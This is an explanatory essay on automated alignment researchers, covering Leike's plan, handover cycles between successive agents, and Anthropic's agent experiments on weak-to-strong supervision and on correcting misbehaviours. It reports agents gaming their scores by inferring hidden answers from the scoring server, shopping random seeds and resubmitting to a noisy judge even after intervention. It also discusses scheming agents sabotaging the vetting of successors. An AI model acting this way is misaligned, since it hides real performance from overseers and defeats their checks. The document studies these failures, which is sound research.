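# Automated alignment researchers: what they can do, what safety may cost them, and whether they can replace human researchers

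## What is an automated alignment researcher, and why build one?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Alignment researchers look for training methods that achieve this and tests that show whether a method has worked. Capability research, by contrast, makes systems more capable, regardless of how they use that capability. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. It proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results.

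The case for building an automated alignment researcher begins with a weakness in how companies align chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. This method works only as well as people can judge the answers. Most people can tell whether a summary of a news story is accurate, but hardly anyone could judge a million lines of unfamiliar code. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from the expectation that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that current methods will therefore eventually stop working.

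### What the work consists of

Much alignment research looks like ordinary machine-learning work. For example, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. A researcher who wants to correct it reads about earlier attempts, thinks of a new way to train the model, trains it, and counts how often it still gives in to the user. The researcher then checks whether the correction holds on questions that weren't used to develop it, and whether the model has become worse at mathematics or at following instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe this as a slow loop and say that researchers' time is the scarce resource.

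Researchers also have to test their methods for detecting misbehavior. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave and then see whether their methods catch it. OpenAI planned to test its whole procedure this way, because a detector that misses a planted fault will probably also miss one that arises on its own.

Alignment researchers also have to decide what would count as evidence. They can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they measure stand-ins, such as a model's answers in an honesty test, and judge how much they can infer from a good score about the behaviour that matters. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, ranks this judgement among the most important tasks in the field. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment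 work*, classes it as conceptual alignment research, which rests on argument and judgement. He distinguishes this from empirical alignment research, which involves designing and running experiments once somebody has settled what to aim for. In practice the same people tend to do both, and he thinks designing the measure is often the hardest part of an experiment.

In the 2023 podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, host Daniel Filan asked Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, what it would mean for an AI system to do all this. Leike expected AI to take over one type of task after another, rather than replace one employee after another, while people concentrated on the tasks that were left. To get a great deal of work out of the system, he wanted it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. This is because, if people's time sets the pace, the same team can get through ten times as much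 research when people still have to do one task in ten, and a hundred times as much when they have to do one in a hundred.

Leike expected the wider AI industry to automate the engineering, meaning writing and running experiments, because capability research needs it too. He saw the alignment team's job as automating the rest. That includes large questions, such as how to make progress in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and small ones, such as what to try next after finishing a paper. He thought this remaining work was substantial, partly because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising.

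### Leike's minimal viable product

Leike had proposed the plan in 2022, starting from the premise that humanity can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A complete and permanent solution to alignment may or may not be within our current ability, so researchers who insist on solving the whole problem themselves may be attempting something out of reach.

He suggested the smaller goal of building an AI system that is aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable systems. He called it a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth using. Researchers would use it to find better alignment methods, apply those methods to a more capable system, and so work their way up to a full solution, if one exists.

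Leike did not require an automated alignment researcher to be smarter than the best human experts or to be fully aligned. It could withhold some of what it knew and still be useful, provided that it sometimes said helpful things. It would not need access to the open internet or any way of acting in the physical world.

He preferred this route mostly because it could supply more labour. Alignment had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and an organisation that can automate research can turn money into progress by buying computing power. Machines also work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Leike told Filan that recruiting AI is like recruiting people, except that it scales far better because all it takes is more processors.

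The argument relies more on another reason, Leike's claim that judging an idea is often easier than having it. He repeated this about alignment research specifically on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. If he is right, people don't need to be as inventive as the machine, because they can ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. How much this helps depends on the judge, though, because a judge with a blind spot who picks from a million ideas may well choose the one that benefits most from it.

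Leike answered worries of this kind by arguing that if people cannot evaluate an alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they cannot evaluate other people's proposals either, so human research cannot progress. This argument holds as long as machine-made and human-made proposals are about equally hard to check, which Bowkis and colleagues dispute.

Leike also said the plan's main downside is that a system that speeds up alignment research may be similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more, because empirical alignment research and machine learning in general involve largely the same daily work (training models, running experiments, reading results). He answered that AI systems would probably be automating machine-learning research by the time they could contribute much to alignment. In that case, an alignment MVP would not change the overall rate of progress.

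The forecast behind this answer has held up fairly well. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, although no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. *AI #193*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, quotes a warning from the AI company Anthropic's stock-market listing filing that the company may soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotton-Barratt agrees that empirical alignment research and capability research need much the same abilities. He concludes that there is little point in hurrying to automate empirical alignment research, since that will happen anyway, and that people should prepare by working out what the experiments ought to measure. These sources support Leike's claim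 that an alignment MVP would add little to the speed of AI development, but his answer does not settle whether alignment research would keep up with that speed.

### From proposal to working systems

OpenAI set up a team to pursue the idea in July 2023. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on a very large scale to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The team gave itself four years to do this.

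The team itself had to align the first such researcher. It planned to get the training signal from scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue over an answer so that a person can see its weaknesses. The team also planned to study how a model applies what it learns on tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and the exercises with deliberately misaligned models would test whether any of these methods worked. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines an alignment tax as any extra cost of making an AI system aligned. Leike expected a high alignment tax to be acceptable for his automated researcher.

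In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more explicit argument for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people work out how to build one without AI labour. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and then continue with its help. He argues that building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could complete the humans-only path could also build the MVP and finish the job with its help. The MVP path might also work for people who could build the MVP but could not do the rest alone.

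This comparison allows that both paths could fail, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. People might not be clever enough to build even the MVP, or the MVP might not be enough to get the rest of the way. The remaining options would be to refrain from building superintelligence or to look for ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. Even then, he thinks, automated research short of an MVP could help by producing evidence that the situation is that bad.

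Carlsmith puts more weight on speed than Leike did in his original case. The scenario that worries him most is one in which AI labour accelerates capability research while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour. He also sets a higher standard: his alignment MVP must safely perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, whereas Leike asked only for a system that speeds the research up. Neither standard requires humans to stop taking part. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound, and he notes that an MVP might depend on human supervision for a long time before then.

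The first working systems appeared in 2026 at Anthropic, where Leike now works. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, and shared findings and code with one another. They did much better on the study's measure of success than two of the human researchers had. Chen and colleagues followed with agents running on a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, that search for training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception.

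The name fits these agents because they propose, run and interpret research, though people chose the problems and the scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) cautions that the weak-teacher result does not make current models "general-purpose alignment scientists", because the team deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and most alignment problems have no such measure. Even on that problem, the agents tried reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score should measure. A coding model reward hacks, for example, when it tampers with tests so that broken code appears to pass.

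Leike has grown more hopeful since 2022. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". In it, he recalls that some early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning gamed their tests or lied a lot, and that nobody could be sure in advance that alignment methods would keep working as companies scaled up that kind of training.

### How one agent helps to align the next

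Leike never expected the first automated researcher to align a superintelligence directly. Its first assignment, he told Filan, would be to work out how to align the next version of itself, which could then take on more of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues turn this into a simple model. They number successive AI agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, each more capable than the one before, and describe a cycle:

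1. The developer establishes that Agent 0 is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, look for ways to align Agent N+1.
3. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence), the probability that the new agent has no such hidden goal, given everything they have found.
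4. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2.

As defined here, an agent is scheming only if it has a hidden goal and a strategy for pursuing it, so an agent that occasionally games a test is misbehaving but not necessarily scheming. The estimate must also be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the agents that receive a 95% assessment should turn out not to be scheming. If Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to check that research well enough to judge Agent N+1's successor.

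Agents take over more of the work as the cycle repeats. Early on, they write code, run experiments and watch other models for misbehaviour, while people set the targets and interpret the evidence. Later, the agents invent their own methods and measures and assemble the safety assessments, while people review the results, much as a funding body reviews the results of its grants. The hope is that each step in capability is small enough for Agent N to do the alignment research that Agent N+1 requires.

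Taking smaller steps requires more handovers, and the risks add up. Suppose each handover had an independent 2% chance of letting a scheming agent through. Over ten handovers, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a scheming agent that got through early would then help vet its successors.

Bowkis and colleagues list three ways the cycle can fail. The first is sabotage. If the initial assessment is wrong and Agent 0 is in fact scheming, it can undermine the research on Agent 1, and the damage carries over to later agents. Second, agents and people together may find no way to align Agent N+1. This is the most benign failure, because everyone knows about it and a willing developer can hold the new agent back. Third, the research may contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that people deploy a misaligned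 agent believing it is safe. This can happen even if no agent is scheming, because human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks.

Carlsmith also describes a more mundane failure, which he considers extremely serious. A developer might have a good alignment MVP but not give it the time, computing power and staff that the remaining research needs.

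## Can AI agents find better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones?

Anthropic's first automated researchers studied how much a capable system can learn from a teacher who often misjudges its work, a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team posed in 2023.

Human supervision of smarter-than-human systems is hard to study directly, because researchers would need tasks that people cannot judge and a way to tell whether the system got them right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses an analogy instead. A small model stands in for the human supervisors, and a much larger model for the smarter-than-human system. The researchers know the right answers but train the larger model only on the small model's labels, a setup called weak-to-strong supervision.

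The student might copy its teacher's mistakes, since the training rewards it for copying the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better than its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user wanted. The teacher would then only have to bring out an ability the student already has.

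### How the score works

Researchers measure accuracy three times on the same test questions. They test the weak teacher, then the strong student after it has learned from the teacher's labels by whatever method they are trying, and finally a copy of the student that has learned from the true answers. This last result is the ceiling, the best they can expect of that student. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

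PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method brings the student to 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly scores 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. Because PGR is a share of the gap between teacher and ceiling, the same score can mean a large or small gain. If the two were only four points apart, a PGR of 0.75 would mean a gain of three points rather than 15.

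Calculating a PGR requires the true answers, which people wouldn't have for a system beyond human judgement. They would have to test a method on problems they can check, then trust it on problems they can't. This is why it matters so much whether a method still works on data other than the data used to find it.

Burns and colleagues got encouraging but uneven results. On standard language tests, GPT-4 trained on labels from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. This rose to nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions. It recovered much less of the gap in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

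They also named two ways their analogy may make the methods look better than they are. A future system will probably know a lot about how people think, so it may easily predict and copy its human supervisors' mistakes, whereas today's large models have little reason to have learned the mistakes of a particular small model. Today's models have also already seen plenty of human-level work in their pretraining text. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because no such examples of it exist.

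### Nine agents and a scoreboard

Wen and colleagues used open-weights models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen family. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, both tiny by current standards. They wanted a teacher that did better than guessing, a sizeable gap between teacher and student, and training runs that finished in under two hours.

The researchers built three datasets of two-way choices. In the chat dataset, the model picks the better of two replies. In the other two, it classifies a solution to a mathematics problem, or a piece of code, as correct or incorrect. Each dataset has two hidden tests, one drawn from the same kind of data as the training examples and one from different or harder data. The agents searched for methods only on the chat dataset, because on mathematics and code they kept finding ways to get the right answer without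 using the teacher's labels or the student's own knowledge, which would have made the scores meaningless.

For a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods. The simplest trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another trained it only on the labels the teacher was most confident in. A third was meant to draw answers out of the student without any labels. In the fourth, the student learned to write critiques that helped the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

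Then the nine Claude agents started work. Each was given a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others, and decided the rest itself. Each also had the code for the human baselines and its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which it could train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and copied one another's code from a common store. None of them had the answers to the training or test questions, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked, and the server returned a PGR.

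After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97 on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues had struggled most. The student had learned almost as much from a weak teacher as it would have from the true answers. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

### What one of the methods does

The authors describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One that scored 0.78 is worth going through, because it is the one they later tried on a commercial model. It treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others, and it works roughly like this:

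1. Before any training, ask the student which of two replies is better. Ask in several wordings, and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly it leans each time.
2. For every pair of replies, note how confident the teacher was, how strong and how steady the student's leaning was, and whether the two agree.
3. Estimate from these features how often the teacher goes wrong on pairs of this kind. This step uses no true answers. It looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
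4. Combine the student's leaning with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that the first reply is better.
5. Train the student on those probabilities, use its improved predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and go round a second time.

Here is a made-up example of the fourth step. Suppose the student gives the first reply a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher labels the second as better. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time on such pairs, the combined probability for the first reply is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the first reply is still favored. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same formula gives about 21%, which favors the second. The student still learns from the teacher but gives less weight to labels that are probably wrong.

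Statisticians call this general approach expectation-maximisation (EM), and the agents' contribution was to adapt it to this problem. Most of the other methods are about as easy to follow. The one that scored 0.93 searches the student's internal activity for a direction that tracks the better reply, then rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places. Wen and colleagues found a few of the ideas alien but could still understand all of them, and checking the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that judging an idea is easier than having it, at least on this problem.

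They also checked whether the agents were just adding one technique to another. The methods became more complex at first, but later the scores kept rising while the methods' complexity stayed nearly flat.

### Is 0.23 a fair comparison?

The two researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the nine agents could invent their own and started with the researchers' code. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours combined, a seventh of the agents' total. So we can't tell from the experiment what two people would have achieved if they had spent months inventing methods of their own against the same scoreboard.

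One of the agents' simpler methods suggests that the baseline was rather low. It trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then, with smaller adjustments, on all of them. The first phase is close to one of the four methods that the researchers tuned, yet the agents' method scored 0.68 and the researchers' methods reached 0.23 at most. The second phase may explain the difference. Researchers might also have found this combination with more time, since combining two known methods is a natural thing to try.

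The agents' result is still impressive, though I would state it more narrowly than the headline comparison suggests. For $18,000, agents took a well-posed problem with a mediocre known solution and found a very good one, at least on the data they had.

### What happened without assigned directions

In another experiment, nine agents were not given different starting points. They soon settled on similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than the agents with different starting points and finished with lower scores, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

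To track this narrowing, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. H is 0 when all nine agents work in one family and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, when each works in a different one. Entropy fell quickly among the agents without assigned directions and much less among those with them.

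In smaller trials during development, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. Having to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing led them to run full experiments before they had checked the assumption behind an idea with a small test. They also did worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. That list leaned heavily towards self-training too, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

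Anthropic thinks the main result suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. But people supplied the variety that made those experiments useful. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, says that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played in this research. That understates the work of the people who built the datasets and threw out the invalid results, but proposing directions was the contribution that the agents were worst at replacing. The narrowing of the agents' ideas is also a small example of a problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues, who expect copies of one model to produce more correlated research than a group of people would. Agreement among nine agents may therefore be much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions.

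### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. They let themselves adjust the settings but not add or remove parts. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on code. It depended heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

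The mathematics result is probably the best evidence that the agents found something real, because they did not use that data when searching for methods. But it doesn't show that the methods work on other models, and the authors warn that an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Researchers also tested the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, training the model to predict which replies people find helpful. Their best configuration gained only 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. The method requires the model to lean clearly toward an answer before training, and on this data its leanings were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured those leanings too crudely, because they had the model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

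Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the EM method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method with a PGR of 0.97 therefore seems not to have had a production trial. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* follows the announcement and reports that the winning method's effect vanished, but one unsuccessful trial of a different method doesn't show that. Still, nobody has yet shown that any of these methods improves a commercial model, which would be the natural test of their practical value.

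Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, people could use it to train other agents to evaluate research that is much harder to score, for example by judging whether a proposed project is well designed. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* lists weak-to-strong generalization among several areas where PGR already makes progress measurable. A method that fails when the student's leanings are weak would be unreliable beyond those areas, because the student would probably have weak leanings on hard judgements.

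### How the agents gamed the score

The agents sometimes got around the problem instead of solving it. Some ignored the teacher and used patterns in the data that happened to go with the right answer. Others worked out the answers to coding questions directly, used the scoring server's replies to infer hidden answers, or tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. But no one on the team had predicted the tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others.

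Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their attempts and went on as before. The second, different test did not reliably expose tricks either, because some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the new data.

Letting agents score as many methods as they like can inflate a result even when every agent behaves well. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the teacher's accuracy is 20 points below the ceiling. Chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 80% by about 1.3 points, or 0.06 in PGR. Reporting the best score from a hundred equally good methods with independent errors would overstate PGR by about 0.16 on average. Agents can add to the error by building each round on a method that scored best in the last round by luck. An error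 this large could turn a true PGR of 0.8 into a reported 0.97, but it could hardly explain the whole rise from 0.23.

Burns and colleagues faced the same temptation, since they too checked their methods against the true answers many times. To guard against it, they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks until the end. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

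### Evidence from other teams

The code and data are public, but the closest outside tests have used other tasks, so they show how such agents behave without checking the 0.97 figure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 post from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents share findings and compete on a leaderboard for about 16 hours. In one run, the agents had to teach a model made-up bundles of concepts. Scores climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival. Another had decided the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit it.

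The agents did worse on a second task, which was to gather evidence for a blog post that an AI judge then scored. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a high one. They continued even after the researchers stepped in, and a rerun with a different Claude model ended much the same way. One agent returned to real research after a restart cleared its memory of the run, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

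Telling agents that a hidden test exists may help, though the evidence is mixed. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to detect and split up passages in Quran recitation data, and all twelve runs produced a working program. One type of agent avoided tricks that would not generalise, even when this lowered its score. Another pushed its score as far as it could and memorised the examples used to score it. It stopped memorising once the instructions included a single paragraph disclosing that there was a held-out test. But when a commenter on the Arcadia post told Claude that its true goal in an image-processing task was a hidden test, its last 13 submissions were still the same program with different random seeds.

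These differences between agents suggest that giving an AI system a number to improve doesn't inevitably lead to score-chasing. Still, researchers can't count on instructions to prevent it, so they need at least one test whose score the agents never see. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026), a study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, includes such a test by requiring each winning method to work on a held-out benchmark as well.

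## Can AI agents find training methods that correct misbehaviour in other models?

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment worked on one problem with one score. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues used a similar approach, asking agents to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to social bias, in small open-weights models. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title of a later version omits "Reliably" and describes the failures as "Well-characterized". The new title fits better because the agents worked only on failures that public benchmarks already measured.

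### One cycle of research

A separate team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Before the team proposed anything, four other agents searched the web for earlier work on the failure and wrote up the methods they found as short recipes. The team also got a briefing that described the misbehaviour, listed the benchmarks that would count towards its score, and gave the model's current result on each. The briefing contained no test questions.

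Each agent then repeated this cycle:

1. It reads the survey and the team's leaderboard, ranks a few possible methods and picks one.
2. It writes a "mini-paper" that explains the method, why it should work and what data it needs. The text contains no results, and the system freezes it before training starts, so the agent can't change its reasons to suit the outcome.
3. One AI monitor reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checks that the code does what the mini-paper describes. If the agent edits the code afterwards, it needs a new approval.
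4. The approved program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model. The scores and a copy of the code go to a forum that all five agents can read.
6. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

A team stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if its scores levelled off.

The monitors also enforced a rule against using answers from Claude, or any other more capable model, as training data, which made the task much harder. Without this rule, an agent could have corrected a small model and raised the scores by training it to imitate Claude. That method would not help align a system more capable than any before it, because there would be no better model to imitate. About three-quarters of the methods instead used answers that the small model had written itself.

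### Headroom closed

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answers 50% of the questions honestly before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 80% of the headroom. The formula resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score.

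Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.8 of the headroom on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is only (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score gets zero overall.

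The reason for this severity is that when Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. In one such trial, on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing), the best method closed 71% of the headroom on the benchmark the agents could see. It closed 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse.

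### Results on the ten failures

The table gives the winning method's geometric mean for each failure, on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods proposed | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
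| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request when the wording disguises it | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
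| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 221 | 26% |

The sycophancy team proposed the most methods and closed the least headroom, though its result might look better under an average other than the geometric mean. Its winning method closed about two-thirds of the headroom on one benchmark and a third on another, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the remaining one.

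Some design choices make the numbers look better. For each failure, the researchers picked the small model with the most room to improve, so the agents started with models that behaved rather badly. A method also only had to pass a check on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, which would catch a collapse in ability but could miss a smaller loss.

Still, improving several benchmarks at once on all ten failures is a strong result for half an hour of training per attempt.

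### What the methods look like

The deception team worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It answers "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia. It may give a different answer if the user offers a tip for the answer they want to hear, or if it has to continue a passage that gives the capital as Sydney. The team's best method records the model's answers to plain questions, then trains it to give the same answers under these kinds of pressure.

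That training alone might teach the model to contradict whatever a user adds to a question. So the agent also built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it could get both right only if its response depended on whether the statement was true.

On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved the technique by changing how they got those answers. Anthropic explains that the usual way is to prompt the model for them, but the agents used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering the model away from sycophancy produced cleaner training examples.

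How the model learned from its examples mattered more than where they came from. In separate runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary training on example answers. The best method closed 6% of the headroom with public data and 4.5% when agents could also build their own examples, compared with 26% with no restriction. They ran each version only once, so the difference between 6% and 4.5% probably means little, but the gap to 26% is large.

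### Hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models

The operating system blocked the agents from reading the held-out benchmark for each failure. On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark.

Success on the hidden test for prompt injection is better evidence of a general improvement than success on the hidden tests for power seeking and privacy. The researchers wanted each hidden test to probe the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. For prompt injection, they found a quite different setting, in which the model uses tools. For power seeking, they held back some text-adventure games from a benchmark that the agents were already working on, and for privacy, they held back the questions about one regulation.

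Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model questions another, over several turns if needed, to bring out misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. They chose among the leading methods by their hidden-benchmark scores before running these audits, so no method was selected for doing well in Petri. The chosen methods were safer than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and at almost every conversation length.

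The size of the improvement varied a lot, though. In three-turn conversations, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The winning method for deception lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, although it had achieved 82% of the possible improvement on the benchmarks. A model can apparently learn to be honest in most of the situations the benchmarks cover and still deceive fairly often when a persistent questioner invents new ones. The judge scored the worst moment of each conversation, so one lie was enough for a bad score.

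Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the same two leaderboards. A middling deception method scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, a middling method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The last gains on a leaderboard may therefore improve the score more than the model's behaviour. There may have been little left to learn from the benchmarks by then, or the small models may have been near the limit of what they could learn. With only four methods per failure, the researchers could not rule out that audit scores were still improving slowly.

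The methods did work on larger models. Each method is a program, so researchers can run it on a different model without further help from the agents. They tried models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the hidden benchmark persisted. For four of the ten failures, the larger model also came from a different developer, so those methods can't depend entirely on quirks of the original model. The largest models in this test had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

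In another experiment, two teams of twelve agents spent a week trying to correct ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger, and all ten problems became less severe on both. This is some evidence that correcting one kind of misbehaviour doesn't have to make another worse, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour in general, because the teams were optimising the Petri score itself. They also found methods that scored better but made the models refuse more harmless requests, and the evaluator rejected those methods. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a test closer to commercial use.

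### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. The team then implemented each proposal and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

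On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. It took them 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the automated researchers closed 85% of the headroom and the human researchers 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method scored 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' method closed 82% of the headroom, so the human one must have closed about 68%. Both methods used much the same idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked plainly.

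The gap was wider on other failures. Chen and colleagues report that the agents scored 67% on jailbreaks, while the best of seven human ideas scored 10%. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

A good idea can still score zero, because a method gets zero if it fails the ability check, or if it improves most benchmarks but slightly worsens one. An agent could see either problem in its results and try to fix it, but the human researchers got only one attempt. The researcher who wrote the best deception proposal described its training settings as starting values that somebody would need to tune.

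The agents could choose the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues point out that the highest of that many noisy scores is partly due to luck, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

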